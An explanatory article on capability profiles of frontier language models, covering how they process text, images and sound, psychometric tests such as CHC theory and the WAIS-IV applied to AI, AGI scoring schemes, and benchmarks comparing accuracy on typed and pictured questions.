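# Capability profiles of frontier language models: how skill with text compares with seeing, hearing, remembering and speed

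## What a capability profile is, and how a model takes in text, images and sound

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a large amount of it. Most of the leading models are now multimodal, meaning that they also accept pictures and, in some cases, sound and video. They are much better at some mental tasks than at others. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians had checked all of it a day later, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly,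 Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, contains a set of questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

A capability profile records this kind of difference by listing a model's scores on several abilities separately instead of adding them into one total. The scores need a common scale, which is usually based on human performance. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the human average from the model's score on a task, then divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. The result shows how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. It is capped at 3 in either direction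 so that one superhuman score doesn't outweigh the rest. The paper's worked example scores two Google models on a mathematics competition for school students (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| Model | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro stood near the top 3% of people in mathematics and near the bottom 16% in visual reasoning. A model somewhat better than a typical person at both tasks could have the same average, 0.49. The last column is the standard deviation of the model's own scores, which would be zero if the model were equally far above or below people on every task. Two tasks are too few to characterize a model, and Morris and colleagues offer them only as an illustration. The baselines also differ. The mathematics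 score compares the model with experts, so the gap between the two skills would probably be wider in a comparison with ordinary adults.

A total score can also hide the complete lack of an ability. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues score models in ten domains. They point out that a system could score 90% overall and zero on storing new memories, which would leave it with a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Totals can hide differences within a single domain too. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, no model led on every ability, and models with similar totals had different strengths.

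People's abilities are uneven too, so Morris and colleagues compare models with groups of people and count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. Profiles also go out of date quickly. Gemini's visual score in the table rose by 1.5 standard deviations in one generation. On the picture questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%.

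### History: the word "jagged"

Many writers call an uneven profile "jagged", a word that goes back to a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. It describes a field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked either alone or with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On product-development tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. On a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, against 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The "frontier" is the edge of what AI can do, and the paper calls it jagged because two tasks that look equally hard may lie on opposite sides of it. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted about "jagged intelligence", with the example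 of a model that took 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, responded by pointing to it, and Karpathy allowed that the word might have come from there. The models in both examples are long out of date.

### From a photograph to an answer

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so any input must first be converted into vectors. To convert text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector for each one. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that accepts text, images, sound and video and has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens.

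Pictures usually have no such vocabulary. A second neural network, the encoder, computes vectors from the pixels, and a small connecting part, the projector, converts them into the form that the language model expects. Suppose someone gives a model a photograph of a kitchen table and asks, "How many of these mugs have no steam?" In Gemma 3, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, the photograph takes the following path, with figures from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026):

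1. The photograph enters at 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each.
2. A pooling step averages neighbouring vectors and shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. That leaves 256 vectors.
3. The projector multiplies each vector by a matrix, which gives it the same length as the vectors for text. These are the visual tokens.
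4. The tokenizer turns the question into a dozen or so text tokens, which join the visual tokens in one sequence.
5. The language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the sequence. The model then repeats the computation on the longer sequence until the answer is complete.

The language model has to count the mugs from that sequence of 256 vectors, each representing a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A wisp of steam much narrower than that shares its vector with the rim of the mug and the wall behind it. The model can't go back to the original pixels unless a tool lets it crop or enlarge the photograph. "Seeing" here therefore means computing from a summary of the image, though this doesn't show that pooling is why models miscount.

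Models summarise images in different ways. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a system that joins neighbouring vectors end to end instead of averaging them. It keeps 196 visual tokens for a 448 by 448 pixel image, so each token covers a square of only 32 by 32 pixels.

Sound goes through similar steps. The software in Qwen3.8-Omni first converts a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then produces one token for every 16 columns, or 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second spoken question becomes about 63 tokens. A separate encoder handles the direction and distance of sounds. All these tokens enter the sequence in time order, with timestamps written as ordinary text, so that the model can match a sound to a video frame. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the language model instead receives each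 recording twice, once as continuous vectors and once as tokens from a fixed set.

Most of these systems start with a language model already trained on text. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual recipe, in which developers freeze the language model, train only the projector on pictures with text, and then train the two together. The Qwen Team also began with a frozen language model, then trained all the parts on about 2.5 trillion tokens, including 1.1 trillion of text and 0.35 trillion of images.

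All of this is based on models with published designs. Developers often do not disclose how their newest systems work, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, so the best-scoring models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may differ in the details.

### Context window, weights and reasoning effort

The context window is the amount of input and output, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Qwen3.8-Omni has a context window of one million tokens. At 160 milliseconds of sound per token, it would hold about 44 hours of sound if it contained nothing else.

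Weights are the numbers inside the network that are set during training. The encoder in Gemma 3 has about 417 million of them. Weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so a conversation changes only what is in the context window.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much intermediate text a model writes before it answers. This text joins the sequence like any other, and the model can build on it. The setting can change a model's relative strengths as well as its overall scores. Kelly and colleagues report the chance that a model succeeds on all sixteen tries, four at each of four closely related questions. With low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote 14 thinking tokens on average and scored 57.2% on mathematical and symbolic tasks and 83.7% on vision. With the highest effort, it wrote 204 and scored 98.3% and 90.2%. The model therefore looks much better at vision than at symbolic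 tasks with low effort, but slightly worse with the highest. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, hardly changed. A profile that leaves out the effort level is hard to interpret.

### What memory can mean when the weights are fixed

Psychologists distinguish working memory from long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues define working memory as the ability to maintain, manipulate and update information in active attention. In a language model, this information sits in the context window, so a test of working memory measures how well the model uses what is there. For example, a tester might give the model a short list of digits, then a series of changes to the list, and ask for the final list. The window's size limits how much information can be present, but a model whose window can hold the text of a shelf of books may still lose track of four items.

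Long-term memory storage means keeping newly learned information after the task or session has ended. A model with fixed weights can't do this alone, because nothing from the session remains once the context window empties. Developers can feed the old conversation back in, or let the harness (the software around the model, with its prompts, tools and files) save notes and load them next time. They can also change the weights, for example by training a small add-on.

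Researchers disagree about whether saved notes count as a model's memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows as a workaround that hides a missing ability, takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and its parts may not be separable. They concede that, by this standard, handing a person a calculator would make them more intelligent. The two groups disagree about what to measure, so a score of zero for a bare model and a high score for the same model with a notebook can both be correct, as long as evaluators report the harness with each score.

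### Weakness, inconsistency and failed integration

People who say that a model is "bad at images" may mean any of three things, and each needs a different test.

They may mean that the model is weak in one modality, or form of input. The question about the coffee mugs tests for this. It has no typed counterpart, because a typed description of the scene would reveal the count, so the model has to be compared with people or with a specialist system, a model built for one task such as outlining objects. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) compares six leading models with both, where figures exist, across 34 visual capabilities.

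A model may handle the same content differently when it arrives in a different form. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, either as typed text or as a picture of the same words in black on white. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, solved 93.6% of the typed problems and 30.7% of the pictured ones. This drop in accuracy is called the modality gap. When the model first copied out the pictured words and then received its own copy as text, it solved 94.8%, so trouble reading the words doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, had no gap on these problems (95.8% typed, 96.5% pictured). But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent answers. A model could solve 95% of the problems in each form and miss different ones, which would only show up if its answers were compared one by one.

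Or they may mean that the model fails to combine modalities when neither is enough alone. Suppose a photograph shows three doors, each with its own colour and number, and a recorded voice says that the key is behind the green one. The model is asked for the number of the door hiding the key, so it needs the colour from the recording and the number from the photograph. A wrong answer proves little by itself, since the model may have misheard the colour or misread the number. The test needs two more questions, one about the recording alone (which colour did the voice name?) and one about the photograph alone (which number is on the green door?). If the model gets both of those right and still gives the wrong number for the key, it has failed to combine the two sources.

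## Whole profiles drawn with human ability tests

A profile depends on which abilities its makers measure separately. Researchers profiling whole models have borrowed their choice of abilities from psychologists, who have studied for more than a century how human abilities vary together. The most widely used result of that work is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Most of the major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it.

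### From test scores to abilities

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for working out which tests draw on the same ability. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, reports an analysis that McGrew and Carroll began together in 2003. The data came from 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 and covered 46 tests of vocabulary, reasoning, memory, speed and other skills. In outline, the method works like this:

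1. Compute the correlation between every pair of tests. For 46 tests that makes 1,035 correlations. In data like these they are mostly positive, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.
2. Assume that a few hidden variables, the factors, lie behind the scores. A person's score on a test is then a weighted sum of general ability, one or more broad abilities, and a remainder that belongs to that test alone. Psychologists call the weights loadings.
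3. Find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. If the factors are independent of each other, each shared factor adds the product of the two tests' loadings to their correlation. Two timed tests, Visual Matching and Pair Cancellation, had loadings of 0.68 and 0.79 on one factor, so that factor contributes 0.68 × 0.79, or 0.54. The general factor adds some more.
4. Name each factor after whatever its tests have in common. The factor behind these two tests is speed.

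The 46 tests yielded one general factor and ten broad ones, among them knowledge, reasoning, short-term memory, vision, hearing and speed. Carroll had described the same kind of structure in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 datasets. He arranged it in three layers, with many narrow abilities (such as scanning a picture for a target) at the bottom, a handful of broad ones above them and general ability at the top. According to *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, the theory now has about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

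Classifying abilities depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Horn held that the general factor was only a statistical abstraction, and Carroll, who believed in it, conceded that it might be a mathematical artifact. McGrew first divided speed into two abilities, then merged them when the division failed in other versions of the model. Critics also say the reasoning is circular, because test designers build tests from the theory and then use the results to confirm it. McGrew, who helped to write the tests in question, considers this criticism out of date. He cites a later study of 66 tests from six batteries, which supported the theory's classification of all but one test.

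A more important limit for models is that CHC theory describes how people differ from each other. People who excel at mathematics but can't form new memories are too rare to have shaped the theory. It is therefore unclear whether a human test measures the same thing in a model.

### History: an intelligence test for ten models

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models parts of the WAIS-IV, the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Two clinical psychologists graded the answers and scaled the scores using the norms for people in their late twenties. Each group of abilities gets an index score, with a human average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

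| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Nine of the ten models reached at least the 99.5th percentile in working memory. Six models accepted images and could take the perceptual tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 10th percentile on these, and the other five were in the bottom 0.3%. In all six, the verbal index exceeded the perceptual index by at least 64 points. About 0.2% of people in the test's norm sample have a gap that large.

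The two high columns came from typed questions and the low one from pictures, so the study can't separate weak reasoning from weak visual perception. In Matrix Reasoning, one of the perceptual tests, the test-taker picks the missing piece of a visual pattern. A model can fail it by not finding the rule or by not seeing the shapes correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th percentile on this test, up from the bottom 0.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but both models scored at the bottom on a test of spotting what is missing from a picture.

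Typing also made the memory tests easier. A person hears a string of digits once and has to remember it, while a model can refer to the typed digits as it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conversions gave the models this advantage. Only Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on a phone, had obvious trouble, as it could repeat nine digits forwards but only three backwards. Instructions written for people also caused some errors, because some models replied that they couldn't hear when told to listen.

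The researchers left out the speed tests because they saw no way to run them faithfully, and without them the WAIS-IV gives no overall IQ. All ten models are long out of date.

### Ten domains of ten points

In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues used CHC theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They give each of ten domains 10 points and divide these among narrower abilities. A model that scores more than 95% on a public set of arithmetic word problems gets the 2 points for arithmetic. To test long-term storage, the tester teaches the model something, such as a phone number or a short story, and asks about it in a new session after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience.

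| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

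GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because it counts here as a model that can't process images or sound. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher overall, gaining 18 points in the first four domains and 12 in vision and hearing. The two models had the same scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed. The scores for GPT-5 come from its automatic mode, in which the software decides how long the model reasons.

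Four of the domains depend heavily on the form of the input, and their sub-scores are more informative than their totals.

| Domain | Part | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Text | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Sound | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Pictures and video | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| | Several forms together | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | Perception | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| | Generating images and video | 3 | 0 | 2 |
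| | Visual reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Spatial scanning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hearing | Speech recognition | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| | Quality of the model's own voice | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Speech sounds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Rhythm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Musical judgement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and arithmetic | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Seven other tests | 7 | 0 | 0 |

### One deficit or several

It is tempting to conclude from the first of these tables that GPT-5 has a poor working memory, poor vision, imperfect hearing and poor speed. The second table casts doubt on that. GPT-5 has full marks for working memory with text, 1 point of 4 with pictures and none with sound. A memory that was weak in general should have cost it points with text too. (The text tests are easy, since GPT-4 also has full marks, so they could miss a mild weakness.)

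The memory tests also require skills other than memory. In one, the model sees two collections of pictures and has to say which items appear in both, so a model that can't tell the pictures apart will fail however good its memory is. In another, the model has to remove a bird from a photograph, and it could fail because it is bad at producing images. Similarly, in one of the sound tests the model has to say a sentence and then repeat it in a deeper voice, and it could fail because it is bad at producing speech.

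The possible overcounting can be estimated. GPT-5 lost 43 points in all. It lost 16 of them in vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that involve pictures or sound. Another ten may have the same origin:

- Five of the speed tests that it failed can involve images, sound or a mouse pointer.
- Two of the six tests of retrieval fluency need video or drawing, and GPT-5 scored four out of six.
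- Half of the points for induction, or finding a rule from examples, are for puzzles shown as pictures. GPT-5 lost two of the four points, though the published scores don't reveal which version cost it.
- The last point is for general culture, where some questions ask the model to recognise a face or a song.

Trouble with pictures and sound could therefore account for 16 to 26 of the 43 lost points, across as many as seven domains.

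The difference between text and other kinds of input doesn't fully explain GPT-5's scores. GPT-5 transcribes speech as well as people do but scores zero on rhythm, so its skill varies even within hearing. It also failed two speed tests whose published examples are all typed, such as choosing the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. Those tests count thinking time, and GPT-5 often thinks for a long time. Its zero for storage covers typed material as well, and its zero for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) comes from typed questions.

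Something similar happens in people. According to *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings*, scores on two verbal tests, or on two spatial ones, correlate more strongly than usual even when the tests require different mental operations. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the abilities depend on one another and that many of their tests combine several. This is a reasonable defence of the total score as a measure of what the model can do, but it doesn't justify treating each domain as a separate faculty. Justifying that would require matched tests, in which the model first shows that it can name each picture while it is still in view, and then remembers the same items as words, as pictures and as sounds.

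### What the total depends on

The totals of 27% and 57% are arithmetic means, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that this is wrong for abilities that need each other, and proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/*p*)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, each between 0 and 1. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean. Fourati's coherence-based measure is the average of M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

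| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

The geometric mean is zero for both models because both have a zero for storage, and a product with a zero in it is zero. Fourati prints 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from collapsing. With one billionth it would have printed about 8%. (Fourati also starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

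A single zero also sharply lowers the coherence-based score. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a coherence score of about 38%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical GPT-5 whose storage score rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise by three percentage points, and its coherence score would rise from 24% to about 55%.

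This makes the result very sensitive to how the domains are divided. Psychologists working on CHC theory once treated storage and retrieval as a single broad ability and separated them later. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept them together and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have 2 points out of 10 for memory and no zeros. The same model would then have a geometric mean of 54% over nine domains.

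Neither kind of average suits every purpose. Working for months as someone's assistant needs all ten abilities, so the weakest one may well decide the outcome, and a strict average reflects that better. Many other jobs need only three or four of the abilities.

### Hand grading, coarse points and equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, with examples and some pass marks on public benchmarks, and leave the grading to human judgement. They argue that a fixed set of questions rarely covers the whole skill it is meant to test, and that companies sometimes train their models on the test. Graders can instead rephrase the questions or use the best test available at the time. Two graders may arrive at different totals, which the authors accept because readers can decide whether a grader's judgement seems reasonable. But the scores then have no stated margin of error. Outsiders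 also can't repeat the induction test exactly, because its two sets of puzzles are private.

The points are coarse, so a model can improve for a long time without its score changing and then gain several points at once. In visual perception, a model gets 2 points for mastering one of five tasks and 4 for mastering all five, so going from one task to four adds nothing. The 2 points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading the hands of a clock. GPT-5 scored zero there, so it missed at least one of the requirements, but it may have come close on the others. All 4 points for avoiding hallucinations depend on one error rate being below 5%.

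Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately give every domain equal weight. In people, reasoning tests are good predictors of performance on other mental tasks, which would be an argument for giving reasoning more weight, but they say this relationship may not hold for AI. They also say that other weightings could be reasonable. GPT-5 earns 36 of the 40 points (90%) in knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 (35%) in the other six domains, so its overall score depends heavily on which abilities are given more weight.

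### How the reasoning score has aged

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its newest profile dates from a 2025 model. Much may have changed since then, for example in reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points, two for induction and one for adaptation. In the adaptation test, the player sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning, and has to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

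Hendrycks and colleagues point out that both skills are closely related to ones that the ARC-AGI tests measure. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting.

| Test | Model | Date | Score |
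|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 (High) | 2025 | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | about 18% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
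| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

Chollet and colleagues (2025) report o3's score in *ARC-AGI-2*, and Fourati gives the two scores for GPT-5. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests, published the launch result in *ARC-AGI-3* and noted that people could solve every environment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the foundation's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives Claude's score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

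The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 differ by almost 30 points because they come from different harnesses. The perfect score comes from a harness adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead on the standard harness, which gives a fairer comparison between companies. Whichever score is used, models went from solving almost none of the test to solving most of it in eight months.

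These results don't convert into points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because a grader would still have to test the models on the private puzzles and the card-sorting game. But they make it likely that 7 out of 10 is too low for the best current models.

They also weaken an argument for the coherence-based measure. Fourati supports it partly by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% on this measure is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than 57% is, but this compares only a few numbers for one model. If GPT-6.2 Astra still scores zero for storage when tested without a notebook, its coherence score can't be above 38%, far below its 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

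### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different way to draw a profile. They think earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties, eight of which are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

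The list differs from CHC theory because it draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. For example, it includes attention, which is not one of CHC theory's broad abilities. *How do we measure attention?* explains that attention appears in CHC theory under reasoning, working memory and speed. Unlike CHC theory, the list leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure it alongside every faculty.

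Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the model on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate that faculty as far as possible, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that no model can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. People and models should get the same instructions, the same answer format and the same tools.
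3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people whom the model outperforms, with an estimate of the uncertainty.

With the second stage, people in the WAIS-IV study would have had the digits in front of them in writing, as the models did, and most would presumably have repeated them without error. The models' lead in working memory would then have shrunk or vanished.

Percentiles also avoid the jumps of a points system, because each improvement moves the model past a few more people until it has passed everyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues write that a model below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. They add that a model above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample in each, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample.

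Under this framework, a weakness in vision can still count several times. Burnell and colleagues treat text, vision and hearing as separate parts of perception, but they also want each faculty tested in varied formats. If evaluators average a memory test with pictures and a memory test with text into one memory score, poor vision will again look like poor memory. To avoid this, they would have to report the scores for each format separately.

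The profiles in the paper are hypothetical examples of what results might look like. Many of the tests needed to measure real profiles did not exist when the paper appeared. To encourage people to build them, Burnell and colleagues announced a public contest with $200,000 in prizes, open for entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026. They asked for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities where they saw the largest gaps in testing. They left out perception because it already had many useful benchmarks.

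## The same question given as text and as an image

The intelligence tests and point scales described so far compare typed tasks with picture tasks that differ in content as well as form. A paired experiment avoids this by giving a model the same question twice, once typed and once as an image. (Researchers do the same with spoken versions of written questions.) The content stays constant, so any difference in accuracy should come from the form. But three other things can change along with the form:

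- The model may misread the picture. It would then be answering a different question.
- The input may get longer. An image often takes up many more tokens than the same words do as text, and the extra length could lower accuracy by itself.
- The model may have memorised the typed question. Many test questions have been on the internet for years, and a model could recognise the wording in its usual form but not in a picture.

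### REST: one question in three forms

REST, short for Render-Equivalence Stress Tests, tries to exclude misreading and memorisation. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, ran it on 15 models. The questions come from three well-known benchmarks and a new one:

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.
- ARC has school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.
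- GSM-Symbolic has arithmetic word problems.
- SoEBench has 150 new puzzles in which three to five letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. The model gets clues such as 2A + B = 15 and has to work out the value of a final expression.

Each model gets every question in four separate requests. In the first, it copies out a picture of the question without solving it. In the other three, it answers the question as text, as a picture, and as part text and part picture. The pictures are easy to read, with black letters on white, and the researchers left out long questions and complex formulas. The main scores count only questions where the model copied every letter and digit correctly.

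The Render-Equivalence Rate (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three forms, whether or not it is right:

RER = questions with three identical answers / all questions

The Cross-Modality Failure Rate (CFR) covers only questions that the model gets right in at least one form. It is the share of these that the model gets wrong in another form:

CFR = questions right in one or two forms / questions right in at least one form

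Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions as follows, with letters for its wrong answers.

| Question | Text | Mixed | Image | Same answer? | Right at least once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | yes | yes |
| 6 | B | B | B | yes | no |
| 7 | right | right | C | no | yes |
| 8 | right | A | D | no | yes |
| 9 | B | B | right | no | yes |
| 10 | A | C | D | no | no |

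The model gave the same answer in all three forms for six of the ten questions, so the RER is 60%. It answered eight questions correctly in at least one form but got three of those wrong in another, so the CFR is 3/8, or 37.5%. Its accuracy is 70% with text and 60% with images. The ten-point gap hides most of the inconsistency, because the model solved two questions as text but not as images, and one of these is offset by question 9, which it solved only as an image.

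### What REST found

Averaged over the four benchmarks, the RER ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Even GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, had a CFR of 8.7%, which means that of the questions it could solve in one form, it failed about one in eleven in another form.

We can learn little about modality from the bottom of the range. A model that guessed at random among four options would give three identical answers 6.25% of the time and have a CFR of 97.3%. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny was probably guessing most of the time on MMLU, where its CFR was 97.8% and its accuracy was between 25% and 30% in every form.

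The next table gives accuracy with text and then with images for some of the models, counting only questions that they transcribed perfectly.

| Model | MMLU | GSM-Symbolic | New equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3 / 87.8 | 95.1 / 94.1 | 98.7 / 97.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 / 85.1 | 95.6 / 94.1 | 96.7 / 97.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 81.6 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 50.5 | 42.7 / 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83.3 / 83.5 | 93.6 / 93.0 | 87.2 / 75.2 |
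| InternVL3-14B | 82.9 / 83.0 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 73.3 / 72.7 |
| Phi-4 | 47.0 / 31.4 | 76.5 / 54.5 | 13.3 / 17.3 |

Misreading explains little of this. Including the questions with transcription errors changed no model's average RER by more than two points. The check is imperfect because transcription is a separate request, and a model that can read the picture may still misread it while solving the problem.

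Later work also separates reading from reasoning. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) splits the modality gap into the accuracy a model loses when it works from its own transcription instead of the original text, and the further accuracy it loses when it works directly from the picture. On the word problems that Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, the model scored 1.2 points higher with its own transcription than with the original text, but 64.1 points lower with the picture than with the transcription, for a total gap of 62.9 points. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), models transcribed pictured passages almost perfectly, but when a passage conflicted with what they had learned in training, they used it differently as an image than as text.

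### Is text inherently easier?

Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models "inherently" do better with text, and that memorised questions aren't the main reason. They base this partly on SoEBench, which no model could have seen in training. But on that benchmark, nine of the 15 models scored higher with text and six with images, and several of the differences amount to one or two puzzles out of 150. InternVL3-2B scored 14.0% with text and 33.3% with images.

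Across all 15 models, text was ahead by an average of 6.1 points on MMLU, 5.4 on ARC and 7.5 on GSM-Symbolic, but only 1.0 on the new equations in SoEBench. The researchers also report a statistical test in favour of text (*t* = 17.7), but it pools the answers from all four benchmarks. MMLU supplies more than 10,000 questions and SoEBench only 150, so the new equations hardly affect the result.

If memorisation helped with the typed versions, we would expect a smaller gap on unseen questions. The smaller gap isn't proof, because the equations also contain almost no prose, which may make them easier to read from an image. GSM-Symbolic is evidence against memorisation because it has the largest gap of the four, even though it puts new names and numbers into familiar word problems, which should make memorised answers less useful. A new set of ordinary written questions would be a better test.

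The four commercial models tested in REST were all small, cheap versions: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Three of them can reason before answering, but the researchers ran them with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. REST therefore shows that the form of a question mattered for many models of 2025, but leaves open whether it mattered for the strongest ones.

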